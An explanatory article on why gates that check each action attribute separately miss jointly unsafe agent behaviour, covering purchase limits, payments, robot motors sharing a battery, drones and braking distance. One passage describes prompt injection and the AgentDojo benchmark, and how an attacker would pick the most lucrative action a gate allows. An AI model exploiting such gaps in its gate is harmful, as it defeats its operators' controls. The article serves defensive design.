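# Why per-dimension action limits miss jointly unsafe agent behaviour

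## What per-dimension limits check, and when they are enough

An AI agent is a system, learned or programmed, that chooses and carries out actions. A robot controller sets motor torques, a trading program places orders, and a language model with access to tools sends email or pays bills. Many operators use a gate, which is software outside the agent that allows or refuses each proposed action before it takes effect. A common kind of gate splits an action into attributes, such as amount, recipient, file path or the torque on one motor, and compares each attribute with its own limit. If every attribute passes, the action goes ahead. Such a gate can allow actions that do harm only because of how their attributes combine. This happens with robot motors, vehicle brakes, trading and payment systems, coding agents, and harmful tasks that someone splits over many requests.

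### Actions, attributes and boxes

An action can be described in more or less detail. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses six attributes: the operation, its object, the content, the person or role acting, the tool, and the time. It uses this many because the same text can be harmless as a draft and forbidden as a sent message, so the text alone does not determine what the agent is doing.

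A per-dimension limit is a rule that depends on only one attribute. For a number, it is usually a range, and for a name, path or command, it is usually an allowlist (a list of permitted values). In robotics, the ranges are called box constraints, and each one keeps the command to a single motor between a negative and a positive maximum. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) describes such limits as almost ubiquitous in continuous control tasks.

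Each attribute i has a set Ai of values that pass its check. The gate allows an action exactly when every attribute's value is in its set. The set of allowed actions is therefore the Cartesian product A1 × A2 × ... × An, or "box" for short. With two ranges, the box is a rectangle on a graph. Allowlists have the same structure. Three permitted recipients and four permitted file types make twelve allowed combinations, and no change to the two lists can block only one of them.

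A gate that joins its checks with "and" defines a box only if each check depends on an attribute of its own. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for company software that allows a tool call only if conditions on role, agent, data, budget and human approval all hold. This gate would not define a box if one of its conditions let managers spend up to $10,000 and clerks up to $500. That condition is a joint rule because it depends on role and amount together, even if it is written as a single line in a configuration file.

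Most of what follows uses one example, a company that lets an agent order supplies. Its gate allows at most 10 units per order and at most $100 per unit. Within those limits, the company cares only that no order costs more than $500.

### The swap test

The company would accept an order for 10 units at $50 or one for 5 units at $100, each costing $500. To allow both, the gate must accept a quantity of 10 and a price of $100. Because it checks quantity and price separately, it must also allow an order for 10 units at $100, which costs $1,000, twice the real limit.

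In general, a non-empty set S of actions is a box exactly when, for any two actions a and b in S and any attribute, replacing a's value of that attribute with b's gives an action that is also in S.

Half of the proof is immediate. Suppose S is the box A1 × ... × An and contains both a and b. Then b's value of attribute i is in Ai, and a's other values are in their own sets, so the mixed action passes every check and belongs to S.

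For the other half, suppose that no such replacement ever leads out of S. Let Ai be the set of all values that attribute i takes in S. Every action in S then lies in the box A1 × ... × An, so we only need to show that every action in the box is in S. Pick any action (v1, v2, ..., vn) in the box. For each i, some action s(i) in S has vi as its i-th value. Start from s(1), which has v1 in first place. Replace its second value with v2, the second value of s(2); by assumption the result is still in S. Replace the third value with that of s(3), and continue in the same way. After n − 1 replacements the action is (v1, v2, ..., vn), and it is still in S. So S equals the box.

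The two-attribute version is a standard fact in theoretical computer science. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) state it as closure under "mix and match" and use it to study how many bits two people must exchange when each holds half of an input. This setting resembles a gate because each person can react only to their own half, much as each check uses only its own attribute.

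The notes also stress that the values need no order, so the test applies to an agent's allowlists as well as its ranges, however they are chosen. Suppose a payment is safe when the bank account belongs to the vendor on the invoice, and the company has 100 vendors with one account each. An allowlist of vendors and an allowlist of accounts together pass 10,000 combinations, of which 100 are correct. A smaller box still passes wrong payments unless it covers only one vendor, because a box that contains two correct pairs also contains the two pairs that match each vendor with the other's account. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* makes the same observation about the rule "these two strings are equal". The company needs a joint rule, in this case a table of who owns which account.

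One bad swap proves that no set of per-dimension limits equals the safe set, however carefully they are tuned. Finding one takes two acceptable actions and a judgement about a third. Passing the test is much harder to establish, because every swap between every pair of safe actions must be harmless, so a few dozen good swaps are only weak evidence of a pass.

### Outer and inner boxes

When the safe set is not a box, a designer who wants per-dimension limits has to choose which mistakes to make.

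An outer box contains the whole safe set and therefore some unsafe actions too. *Constraint-based reachability* (2013), a paper on automatic program analysis, gives the usual construction for numbers, which is to find the smallest and largest values each variable takes and form the product of the resulting intervals. In the purchase example, safe orders run up to 10 units and up to $100 per unit, so the construction returns exactly the company's existing gate. These are the tightest limits that never refuse a safe order. Lowering the quantity limit to 9 units would refuse 10 units at $50, and lowering the price limit to $99 would refuse 5 units at $100.

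An inner box lies entirely within the safe set and blocks the safe actions outside it. Limits of 5 units and $100 per unit make an inner box, since the most expensive order they allow costs $500. They also block 10 units at $40, a safe order costing $400. Limits of 10 units and $50 per unit would allow that order but block 2 units at $80. No inner box can contain both 10 units at $50 and 5 units at $100, because it would also contain 10 units at $100, an unsafe order costing $1,000.

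We can measure these mistakes by treating quantity and price as continuous. The outer box has an area of 10 × 100 = 1,000. Up to 5 units, every permitted price is safe, which gives an area of 500. Between 5 and 10 units, prices are safe up to $500 divided by the quantity, which adds 500 × ln 2, or about 347. The safe area is therefore about 847, or 85% of the outer box. Every inner box that starts from zero and whose most expensive order costs exactly $500 has an area of 500, so it covers 59% of the safe set. Because these areas are equal, the choice between limits of 5 units at $100 and 10 units at $50 depends on what the company tends to buy.

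A compromise between the two does not avoid the problem. Limits of 8 units and $80 per unit allow a $640 order but block orders of 10 units at $40 and 5 units at $100.

Several boxes can do better than one. If units come in whole numbers, a gate can reproduce the $500 rule exactly by accepting any order that fits at least one of six boxes. These allow up to 5 units at up to $100 each, up to 6 at up to $83.33, and so on to up to 10 at up to $50. Five boxes would not be enough, because any box containing the highest-priced safe orders for two different quantities from 5 to 10 would also allow the larger quantity at the higher price, which is unsafe. But with six boxes the price limit depends on the quantity, so the gate is applying a joint rule made of boxes.

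### How the error grows with the number of attributes

The problem is worse with more than two attributes. Suppose an action has n attributes, each between 0 and 1, and is safe when they add up to no more than 1. For example, n departments could share one budget, and any of them might need all of it.

Each attribute can reach 1 while the others stay at 0, so the smallest outer box allows every attribute the full range [0,1] and has volume 1. Let Vn(t) be the volume of the set of actions whose n attributes add up to at most t. With one attribute, V1(t) = t. If the last of n attributes equals x, the other n − 1 must add up to at most t − x, so Vn(t) is the integral of Vn−1(t − x) over x from 0 to t. This gives t²/2 for two attributes, t³/6 for three, and tⁿ/n! in general, where n! = 1 × 2 × ... × n. The safe set is the case t = 1, so its volume is 1/n!, which is also its share of the outer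 box.

For the inner box, let the upper limits be u1, ..., un and the lower limits 0, since raising a lower limit only shrinks the box. The box lies within the safe set exactly when u1 + ... + un is at most 1. Its volume is the product of the upper limits, and a product of non-negative numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when the numbers are equal. The largest box therefore has every upper limit equal to 1/n, which gives it a volume of 1/nⁿ, and it covers a fraction n!/nⁿ of the safe set.

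| Number of attributes | Safe share of the outer box | Share of the safe set that the largest inner box keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| 6 | 0.14% | 1.5% |

With six departments, if the limits are loose enough never to block a legitimate combination, only 1/720 of the combinations they allow are within budget. Dividing the budget equally in advance is perfectly safe, but it rules out 98.5% of the combinations within budget, because one department can't use what another leaves unspent.

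Per-dimension limits can fit other rules even worse than they fit a limit on a shared sum. *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019) quotes a result of the mathematician Hadwiger about convex sets, which are sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points. Every convex set in n dimensions fills at least 1/n! of some box around it and contains a box with at least 1/nⁿ of its volume. The set allowed by the sum rule fills exactly 1/n! of its outer box. But the boxes in Hadwiger's result may be tilted to suit the set, and a tilted box limits combinations of attributes, which per-dimension checks cannot do. If the boxes must line up with the given attributes, these fractions have no minimum above zero. For example, if two attributes between 0 and 1 must agree to within 0.01, the outer box is the whole square, of which about 2% is safe, and the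 best inner box keeps about 0.5% of the safe set.

All these figures measure volume, which counts every combination of requests as equally likely, but real requests cluster. If none of the six departments ever requests more than a sixth of the budget, the equal split blocks no requests. If large requests rarely coincide, the loose limits may go years without an overspend.

They cluster differently when someone is looking for the gap. For agents built on language models, the main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The attack works because a language model takes in both instructions and data as text and has no formal way to tell them apart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for such attacks, with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work,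 Slack, travel booking and banking). Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. It measures how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. *AutoDojo* (2026) builds on it to compare ten defences on five models.

An attacker who wants as much money as possible will choose the most lucrative action a gate allows, not an average one. For the purchase gate, that is an order for 10 units at $100.

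### When a box is enough

Per-dimension limits are common partly because they are easy to check, review and tighten. Checking n attributes takes n comparisons and no memory of earlier actions. A reviewer can judge each limit separately. Armesto and Kolb show that, over a fixed set of possible actions, making any condition stricter can only shrink the set of actions the gate allows. An administrator can therefore shorten one allowlist without accidentally permitting something new.

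Kasaura and colleagues describe how robot learning programs usually keep each motor command within its limits. The program passes each output through a function whose values always lie between −1 and 1, then multiplies the result by the motor's maximum, so the controller cannot output a command outside that motor's range. This method does not work for a limit that involves several commands at once, such as a cap on their weighted sum.

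Program analysts face a similar choice when working out which values a program's variables can take. *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* describes methods that treat each variable alone as fast but imprecise, because they cannot encode relations between variables. Methods that do encode relations are much more precise but need far more computation. This trade-off applies only partly to gates, because an analyst has to manipulate whole sets of possible values, while a gate judges one proposed action at a time. Checking that units times price stays within $500 takes one multiplication. When a joint rule for agents does take a lot of effort, the reason is often something other than computation, such as the difficulty of writing the rule down.

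Per-dimension limits can allow every safe action and block every unsafe one when the attributes do not interact. For example, if the only rules are that a certain folder is off limits for all operations and that deletion is off limits in all folders, then swapping folders or operations between two safe actions never produces an unsafe one.

A box can also be safe without being exact, and this is easy to check for a large class of risks. Suppose that raising any attribute, such as the number of units, the price or the torque, never reduces harm when the others are held fixed. Then a box is safe exactly when its top corner, the action with every attribute at its upper limit, is safe. If the top corner is unsafe, so is the box, because the box contains it. If the top corner is safe, so is the rest of the box, because no other action in it has a higher value for any attribute, and so none does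 more harm.

The company only needs to do one multiplication when it sets the limits. The current box is unsafe because ten times $100 is $1,000. The smaller box is safe because five times $100 is $500, and nobody needs to examine the orders in between. If increasing an attribute makes an action safer, as with the number of people who have approved a payment, its worst value is the lower limit.

Behroozi gives the precise condition for linear rules, which have the form "a weighted sum of the attributes is at most b". A box satisfies such a rule exactly when its worst corner does. That corner takes the upper limit of every attribute with a positive weight and the lower limit of every attribute with a negative weight. Each rule therefore needs only one check, even though a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, over a million for 20 attributes. Different rules may have different worst corners.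 For example, "these two attributes must agree to within 0.01" is two linear rules whose worst corners are opposite each other. Behroozi also uses the condition to find the largest inner box by convex optimisation, which standard software solves efficiently, with one constraint per rule. The caveat about volume above applies to this box too.

The same idea applies to attributes that are either present or absent. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules stating which capabilities together enable another. Removing a capability from a safe set always leaves it safe, which is the yes-or-no version of harm never falling as an attribute increases. The top corner is an agent that holds every capability on the allowlist. Testing it means repeatedly adding whatever the current capabilities jointly enable until nothing new appears, then checking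 whether the resulting set contains anything forbidden. Spera's algorithm does this in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

Spera's smallest example of failure has three capabilities. An agent with either of the first two is safe, but an agent with both can gain the third, which is forbidden. The swap test applies here too. Spera presents this as the first formal proof for AI systems built from combined capabilities, while acknowledging that logicians and security researchers have long known about the phenomenon. The data may be more informative than the proof. Of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several prerequisites together. That figure covers dependencies of every kind, most of which presumably have nothing to do with harm, so it does not measure how often allowlists fail, but it suggests that joint conditions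 are not rare in agents' work.

If the top corner is safe, the limits block every harmful action, but they may also block safe ones. For example, limits of 5 units and $100 have a safe top corner, but they block 10 units at $40, which is also safe.

### Sequences of actions

Harm can also build up over several actions, none of which is objectionable alone. The swap test covers this case if we treat the sequence as one action whose attributes are its steps.

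An office assistant might be allowed to read files, browse the web, save notes and send email. It can safely read a secret file and save a private note, or read a public page and email someone outside the company. If the second steps are swapped, reading a public page and saving a note is still safe, but reading a secret file and then emailing someone outside the company can leak the secret.

A stateless check, which uses only the proposed action, cannot distinguish these sequences. If it allows all four steps so that both tasks work, it also allows the leak. To prevent the leak, it would have to forbid either reading secret files or sending external email altogether. That restriction is an inner box, and it would stop one of the company's two tasks from working. Allowing both tasks while preventing the leak requires a history-based check, which also uses a record of earlier actions or of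 where data came from.

Armesto and Kolb state that permission for each step is necessary but not sufficient for a sequence to be permitted. The whole sequence must also satisfy a further condition, which covers matters such as the order of steps, cumulative risk and the separation of duties. In their example, a user may draft a payment instruction and may also approve payments, but the institution forbids one person to do both in the same workflow. The swap test applies here. If Ana drafts one payment and Ben approves it, while Ben drafts another and Ana approves it, both payments are acceptable, but if the approvers are swapped, each person approves their own payment. Armesto and Kolb also point out that a supervisor may approve a whole workflow that includes steps nobody would be allowed to take outside it. This is slightly at odds with calling permission for each step "necessary", and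 it means that checking steps one at a time can block acceptable workflows as well as allow unacceptable ones.

Longer sequences of actions make the problem worse, just as more attributes do. If twenty payments share one budget and the gate allows each payment to use all of it, the earlier calculation applies with n = 20.

### The choice of attributes

So far, an order has had two attributes, quantity and price. The gate can also compute a third, the total, by multiplying them, and limit it to $500. This turns the joint rule into a per-dimension limit, since each of the three checks now depends on a single attribute. Together, the checks allow exactly the safe orders.

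This is consistent with the swap test. With the total as a third attribute, the two orders from before are (10, $50, $500) and (5, $100, $500). Swapping only the price gives (10, $100, $500), which no agent can place because 10 items at $100 cost $1,000. When some attributes are calculated from others, a swap counts as evidence only if it yields a possible action. Here, every possible order that passes all three checks is safe.

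Real policies often use such derived attributes. Armesto and Kolb sketch a policy for an agent that rebooks business trips. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. This policy is a box, with a separate limit on each of three attributes. But the fare rise is the difference between the old and new fares, so a gate that limited each fare separately could not express the $200 limit.

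Derived attributes can also summarise the past. If the gate records what the agent has already spent today, then "spending so far plus this order" is one number with one limit. If the gate sets a flag when the agent reads a secret file, the email rule only has to check the present state and block external email while the flag is set. Tripathi and colleagues similarly treat reliability as a property of the whole path of actions, and their gate rechecks its conditions at each step as the remaining budget and the approvals change.

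Any rule can be written as a per-dimension limit by defining an attribute "this action is safe" and requiring it to be "yes". Whether per-dimension limits miss a danger therefore depends on which attributes are limited. It is more useful to ask which attributes a gate computes and what it needs to compute them. The total price requires a multiplication, while a running total requires a record that persists between actions and a decision about which orders belong together. The gate must also compute these values itself from trusted data, because an agent controlled by an attacker could report any total.

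The choice of what to count together can bring the original problem back. Suppose the company runs two purchasing agents, tracks their spending separately, and limits each to $500 a day, while the department's budget is also $500 a day. Either agent can safely spend $500 on a day when the other spends nothing. But if both spend $500 on the same day, the department spends $1,000 and every check passes.

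## Simulated robots whose motors share one power supply

The motors of a walking robot share a battery much as the two purchasing agents share a budget. Each motor can run at full power while the others rest, but the battery cannot run them all at full power at once. In simulation, researchers can specify this joint limit exactly, train controllers with and without it, and count how often each one exceeds it.

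### Training builds in a box

Many such controllers learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the controller receives the robot's state, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and outputs one command per motor. The simulator then moves the robot and computes a reward, which is a number that increases with forward progress if the robot is a walker. The training program adjusts the controller to make commands that led to high rewards more likely. One attempt at the task is called an episode, and the total reward over an episode is its return.

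The controller is usually a neural network. Standard programs squash each of its outputs into one motor's range, so the set of possible commands is always a box. According to Kasaura and colleagues, the usual squashing function is the hyperbolic tangent. It is smooth, so a small change in an output makes a small change in the command, and the training program can compute which way to adjust the network. Several popular learning algorithms accept only box limits unless modified.

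### Six motors and one battery

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, added a battery limit to a standard simulated walker with six motors. Each motor command a₁, ..., a₆ lies between −1 and 1. The battery limit constrains the commands jointly to ‖a‖₂ ≤ α, where ‖a‖₂ is the square root of a₁² + ... + a₆² and α is 1.

This is a simplified model of power, because a joint's mechanical power also depends on how fast it turns. Kasaura and colleagues gave the same walker a limit that includes speed. They multiplied each motor's torque by the speed of its joint and capped the sum of the positive products at 10. Six torques that are acceptable when the legs move slowly can therefore exceed the cap when the legs move fast.

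The simpler limit already fails the swap test. The commands (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) both have size 1, so the battery can supply either. Combining the first motor's value from the first command with the second motor's value from the second gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose size is √2, about 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1. With all six motors at full strength, the size is √6, about 2.45 times the limit.

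The safe set is a ball of radius 1 inside a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 2. The ball has a volume of π³/6, or about 5.17, and the cube has a volume of 2⁶ = 64, so the ball fills only about 8% of the cube. No smaller box contains every safe command, because any one motor may need its full range while the others rest.

An inner box with limits u₁, ..., u₆ fits inside the ball exactly when u₁² + ... + u₆² is at most 1, because its corners are its farthest points from the center. Its volume is greatest when all six limits equal 1/√6, or about 0.41. The volume is then (2/√6)⁶ = 8/27, or about 0.30, which is 5.7% of the ball's volume. Every action in this box respects the battery limit, but each motor is held to 41% of its strength even when the other five are idle.

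| Number of motors | Share of the box within the limit | Share of the safe commands that the largest inner box keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| 6 | 8.1% | 5.7% |

These percentages again count all commands as equally likely, but a trained controller uses some commands more than others. Stolz and colleagues also trained the walker with its six separate ranges and no battery limit. It walked well, with an average return of 2,178, but only 0.05% of its commands lay within the safe set, compared with about 8% of random commands. Strong commands presumably earned more reward, so training moved the controller towards them without any attacker being involved.

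### Rotors that work against each other

Tighter ranges can work even less well when the motors must stay in balance for a task. Stolz and colleagues simulated a flat drone with two rotors that had to hold its position despite disturbances. When the drone is level, two low thrusts make it sink and two high thrusts make it climb, and either can be safe if there is enough room. One low thrust and one high thrust make it roll, and it has to stay within 15 degrees of level. The safe commands therefore tend to lie in a diagonal band across the square of possible thrusts, and only small boxes fit inside it.

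At each step, the program calculated a large set of commands that would keep the drone within a region from which it could always stay safe. This set filled 28% of the box on average. When Stolz and colleagues required the set to be a box itself, the calculation often had no solution. They attributed this to how poorly a box fits the safe commands.

That failure probably came partly from the method of calculation, as well as from the geometry. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) returned to the same drone task and found usable boxes. With one of their two learning algorithms, a controller limited to boxes earned the highest returns. But the program recalculated the box at every step from the drone's position, speed and tilt. Because these thrust limits change with the drone's state, a designer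 cannot replace them with one fixed range per rotor.

### Turning an unsafe command into a safe one

A purchasing gate can refuse an order and leave everything as it was, but a moving robot needs some command at every step, so a gate for motors usually has to repair an unsafe command. Stolz and colleagues trained a baseline walker without repair, using a standard algorithm and ending the episode whenever a command exceeded the battery limit. Since about 92% of the box is over the limit, episodes kept ending almost as soon as they began, and the walker never learned to walk.

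The simplest repair is for the gate to replace an unsafe command with a random one from the safe set. The robot stays within its limit, but the new command is unrelated to the one the controller proposed.

Closest-point projection keeps more of the proposal because it uses the nearest safe command. If the safe set is a ball centred on zero, the gate divides an oversized command by its size, so six motors at 1 become six motors at 0.41. If the safe set has flat sides, the gate has to solve a small optimisation problem each time.

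Radial scaling moves a command along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. One version, α-projection, leaves safe commands alone and moves unsafe ones only as far as the edge. The version that Stolz and colleagues used, the ray mask, rescales every command:

new command = c + (d_safe / d_box) × (a − c)

Here c is the centre, a is the proposed command, and d_safe and d_box are the distances from c to the edges of the safe set and the box in the direction of a. Towards the corner where all six motors are at 1, these distances are 1 and 2.45, so d_safe/d_box is 0.41. Commands of 1 to all six motors become 0.41 each, and commands of 0.5 become 0.20 each. A motor running alone at 1 stays at 1, because the ball touches the box in that direction.

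The ray mask also weakens commands that were already safe. Six motors at 0.4 are just within the limit, but the mask reduces each to 0.16. Every safe command is still reachable, because the controller can learn to output 0.98 when 0.4 is the right strength.

The generator mask uses a shape called a zonotope. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of arrows g₁, ..., gₚ, called generators, and consists of all points c + β₁g₁ + ... + βₚgₚ in which each β lies between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, a horizontal and a vertical arrow give a rectangle, and adding a diagonal arrow gives a hexagon. With more arrows, the shape can come close to a disc.

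A controller with a generator mask outputs the β values, and the program multiplies them by the arrows to get the motor commands. Each β has its own fixed range, so the controller again chooses from a box, and standard squashing works. As with the total price of an order, changing the attributes turns a joint rule into separate limits. For the walker, Stolz and colleagues built a zonotope inside the ball from 36 arrows, so the controller had to choose 36 numbers instead of six.

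The distributional mask changes the bell curve over commands that a controller often outputs during training. The program draws commands from this curve at random so that the robot tries new movements. The mask sets the curve to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest until the total probability is 1 again. Drawing from the truncated curve is slow. Stolz and colleagues used a random walk inside the safe set that takes N³ steps for N motors, or 216 steps per command for the six-motor walker.

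### Returns and computing time

On the walker, the repairs differed widely in both return and training time. The returns below are averages over ten trained controllers per method.

| Method | Average return | Hours of training | Time relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, where a violation ends the episode | 1.2 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Generator mask | 1,444 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| Replacement | 235 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
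| Ray mask | 1,942 | 0.96 | 2.7 |
| Distributional mask | not evaluated | about 60 | about 170 |

The ray mask's return was 11% below the 2,178 that the walker earned with no battery limit. Returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 1,000 for the ray mask and 1,200 for the unlimited walker, so obeying the limit could reduce the return by more than 11% or not at all. In either case, the walker could learn to walk almost as well with commands that the unlimited walker rarely used.

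The generator mask was faster because it needs only a multiplication, while the ray mask must find an edge of the zonotope for each command. Stolz and colleagues suspected that having 36 outputs made learning harder. In early trials with a cruder zonotope of 12 arrows, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

A fixed limit such as the walker's also takes less computation than one that changes. In another of the paper's tasks, a point had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and the safe commands changed with every move. Training with the generator mask, replacement or the ray mask then took 16 to 19 times as long as the baseline, mostly because the program had to recalculate the safe set, though it still took less than an hour. The average return was −71 for the baseline, −60 with replacement, −20 with the ray mask and 19 with the generator mask.

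### Why projection can stop learning

Stolz and colleagues left closest-point projection out of this comparison, although it was the most common repair at the time. Its known weakness concerns the gradient, the training program's estimate of how a small change in each output would change the reward.

Suppose the best command for the walker is 0.3 on every motor, and the controller proposes 0.9 on every motor. Projection reduces this to 0.41 on each, and would do the same to 0.8 or 1.0. A small step in the right direction therefore leaves the robot's movement unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero and training does not move the controller that way. Changing the balance between the motors still affects the movement, so some learning can continue. At a sharp corner of a safe set, even this effect can disappear, because a whole wedge of unsafe commands has the same nearest safe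 point.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning from Analytic Gradients* that whenever projection onto a zonotope corrects a command for d motors, the gradient keeps at most d − 1 independent directions. The ray mask keeps all d, although it weakens the gradient along the line to the centre.

The experiments used simulators that calculate gradients exactly, where this loss of gradient information should matter most. On a pendulum with a single motor, losing one direction means losing the whole gradient. Two of ten training runs with projection failed to converge there, compared with none with the ray mask and one with no safeguard, so this count is weak evidence by itself. The difference was clearer on the drone, where the average reward was −158 without a safeguard, −252 with the ray mask and −334 with projection. When a penalty was added for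 the distance between the proposed and corrected commands, projection matched training without a safeguard.

In that study, projection made training on the pendulum take 4.5 to 5.1 times as long, and the ray mask took almost twice as long as projection. The walker's ray mask needed much less computation because the centre of its safe set never moved, whereas Walter and colleagues had to estimate a new centre at each step.

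The penalty for corrections also worked well in the 2023 benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, which compared 13 training methods on simulated robots with two to six motors. A very simple method was among the best. It treats projection as part of the robot's environment. The controller proposes a command, the simulator projects it onto the safe set, and the training program learns how well each proposal turns out.

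Some earlier studies had compared their methods with a weaker form of projection. The algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows a command, and then adjust the controller to raise that prediction. In the weaker form, the critic learns only from corrected commands, but the program uses it to judge uncorrected ones, for which it has no data. On a walker with two joint limits, the weaker form earned an average return of 856. Training the critic on the original proposals raised the average to 3,959, and adding the penalty raised it to 4,102.

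More elaborate methods solve the projection problem inside the network and calculate how its solution changes with each output. These were too slow for Kasaura and colleagues to run on the larger robots at normal settings. In a reduced test on a simulated cheetah, one such method scored 7,306 and the plain method with the same underlying algorithm scored 6,787, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in the results. Radial scaling was faster and usually did well, but under one limit on a two-jointed arm, a version of it scored −2 while the plain method scored 18, for reasons Kasaura and colleagues could not explain.

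Together, the two older studies provide good evidence for joint limits but weaker evidence for any particular repair. Stolz and colleagues showed that a ray mask can beat random replacement by a wide margin, but they did not test it against a well-trained projection, which Kasaura and colleagues had found hard to beat.

### Newer methods for limits on one command

In *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (February 2025), Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar reduced how often a controller needs correcting. They first train a separate network, called a normalising flow, that turns random numbers into motor commands. Its training score falls steeply the further a command exceeds the limit, and rises as the commands cover more of the safe set. This method needs only a formula for the size of the violation, whereas an earlier method of this kind needed many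 safe commands to learn from, which are hard to collect when they fill a tiny part of the box.

The controller then chooses the numbers that go into the flow, and projection corrects any unsafe command that comes out. On a walker with two joint limits, controllers using the flow proposed unsafe commands in 1.6% of training steps, compared with 20.4% for the plain projection method with a penalty. On the cheetah with a power limit, the share fell from 46.7% to 5.0%. No unsafe command reached the motors under either method, so the flow reduced the number of corrections but did not make the robots safer. Returns were about the same for both methods.

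The flow made the most difference on safe sets with awkward shapes. In one task, an arm with two motors had to keep a₁² + a₂² between 0.04 and 0.05. The safe commands form a thin ring covering less than 1% of the box. Radial scaling towards the middle of the ring cannot work, because the middle is unsafe, and projection needs a slow general-purpose solver. The plain method proposed unsafe commands in 97% of steps, compared with 0.01% for the flow. Training with the flow was also about ten times as fast.

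The 2026 work of Stolz and colleagues repaired the distributional mask, which had been slow on the walker, and corrected an error in how the controller learned. Scaling up a truncated bell curve requires calculating the share of the original curve that lay inside the safe set. That share changes whenever the controller shifts the curve, but the 2024 version treated it as constant, so the gradient could point in the wrong direction.

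The share is hard to calculate for most shapes, but for a box it is the product of one simple term per motor. Stolz and colleagues therefore calculate it for an inner box and an outer box, then take a weighted average, since the true value must lie between the two. In 6,000 random test cases with two to six dimensions, this average had the smallest typical error. The boxes are used only for this estimate, and the joint limit still determines which commands the robot may use.

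The program also saves time by first drawing up to 100 commands from the ordinary bell curve and keeping the first safe one. It starts the slow random walk only if all 100 are unsafe. If 8% of the curve lies in the safe set, this happens about once in 4,200 commands. It happens much more often when the share is much less than 8%, and training can then still be slow.

The better estimates clearly helped on the task of reaching a goal past several obstacles. With the old approximation, controllers struggled to learn this task in two dimensions and failed in three. Results on the drone were mixed. With one of the two learning algorithms, the old approximation did slightly better than the new ones for safe sets with flat sides. The estimate from the outer box alone often led to the best controllers, even though it was the least accurate in three or more dimensions. All these tasks had only two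 or three commands, so they do not show whether the method is now practical for a six-motor walker.

*Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) still uses projection, applying it to stock control, where many order quantities have to satisfy shared limits. The method sorts the quantities into clusters that share no limits with each other, then solves a separate problem for each cluster in parallel. Its computing time at each step therefore depends on the largest cluster, not the total number of quantities. By the same reasoning, a robot with twelve motors, six on each of two separate batteries, would need two six-motor corrections, which a program could run in parallel.

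## Braking distance and cumulative budgets

A walker's six torques determine whether its battery is overloaded as soon as the controller issues them, but a vehicle's commands can cause harm seconds later, when no further command can prevent it.

Suppose a gate enforces three separate limits on a delivery vehicle: a speed of at most 20 m/s, braking of at most 5 m/s², and a distance of at least 10 m to any obstacle ahead. If the vehicle comes closer than 10 m, the gate applies the brakes fully.

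A vehicle that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). With b = 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s and 6.4 m from 8 m/s. It is therefore safe at 20 m/s with 60 m clear and at 8 m/s with 10 m clear. Combining the first speed with the second distance, 20 m/s with 10 m clear, still passes all three checks, but the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

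Tighter limits can make the vehicle safe, but they also block useful actions. With a minimum distance of 40 m, the vehicle could never pull up to a loading bay. With a top speed of 10 m/s, the 10 m distance would be enough, but the vehicle would have to drive slowly even on empty roads. Tightening the braking limit can even add danger. If the operator lowers it to 4 m/s² to protect the cargo, the gate allows fewer actions, but a stop from 20 m/s now takes 50 m.

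The rule that fits is v² ≤ 2bd, where d is the distance to the obstacle. It depends on speed and distance together.

### Actions that leave a way out

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation. A gate has to keep the vehicle out of such states, so it must judge each action by the state it leads to. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, define the safe action set as the actions after which some policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) can still satisfy every constraint at every later time.

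We can calculate this set exactly for the vehicle. Suppose it is travelling at 15 m/s, receives a new command every 0.1 seconds, and can accelerate at up to 4 m/s². A command is safe if the vehicle could still stop in time by braking fully from the next step on.

| Distance to the obstacle | Safe commands |
|---|---|
| 26 m | all of them |
| 25 m | anything up to accelerating at 3.2 m/s² |
| 24 m | holding speed or braking |
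| 23 m | braking at about 3.3 m/s² or harder |
| 22.5 m | braking at 5 m/s² |
| less than 22.5 m | none |

Each row is a simple range but, like the drone's thrust limits, it changes with the state, so no fixed limit can replace it.

The idea of keeping a way out goes back to at least 2012, when *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* let a simulated robot explore unknown terrain only where it was likely enough to be able to return. In one example, an unseen square could have any of five heights, one of which would block the way back, so moving on was safe with probability 0.8. A robot that required certainty stayed where it was, even though there was much more to discover ahead, while a robot with a lower threshold moved on.

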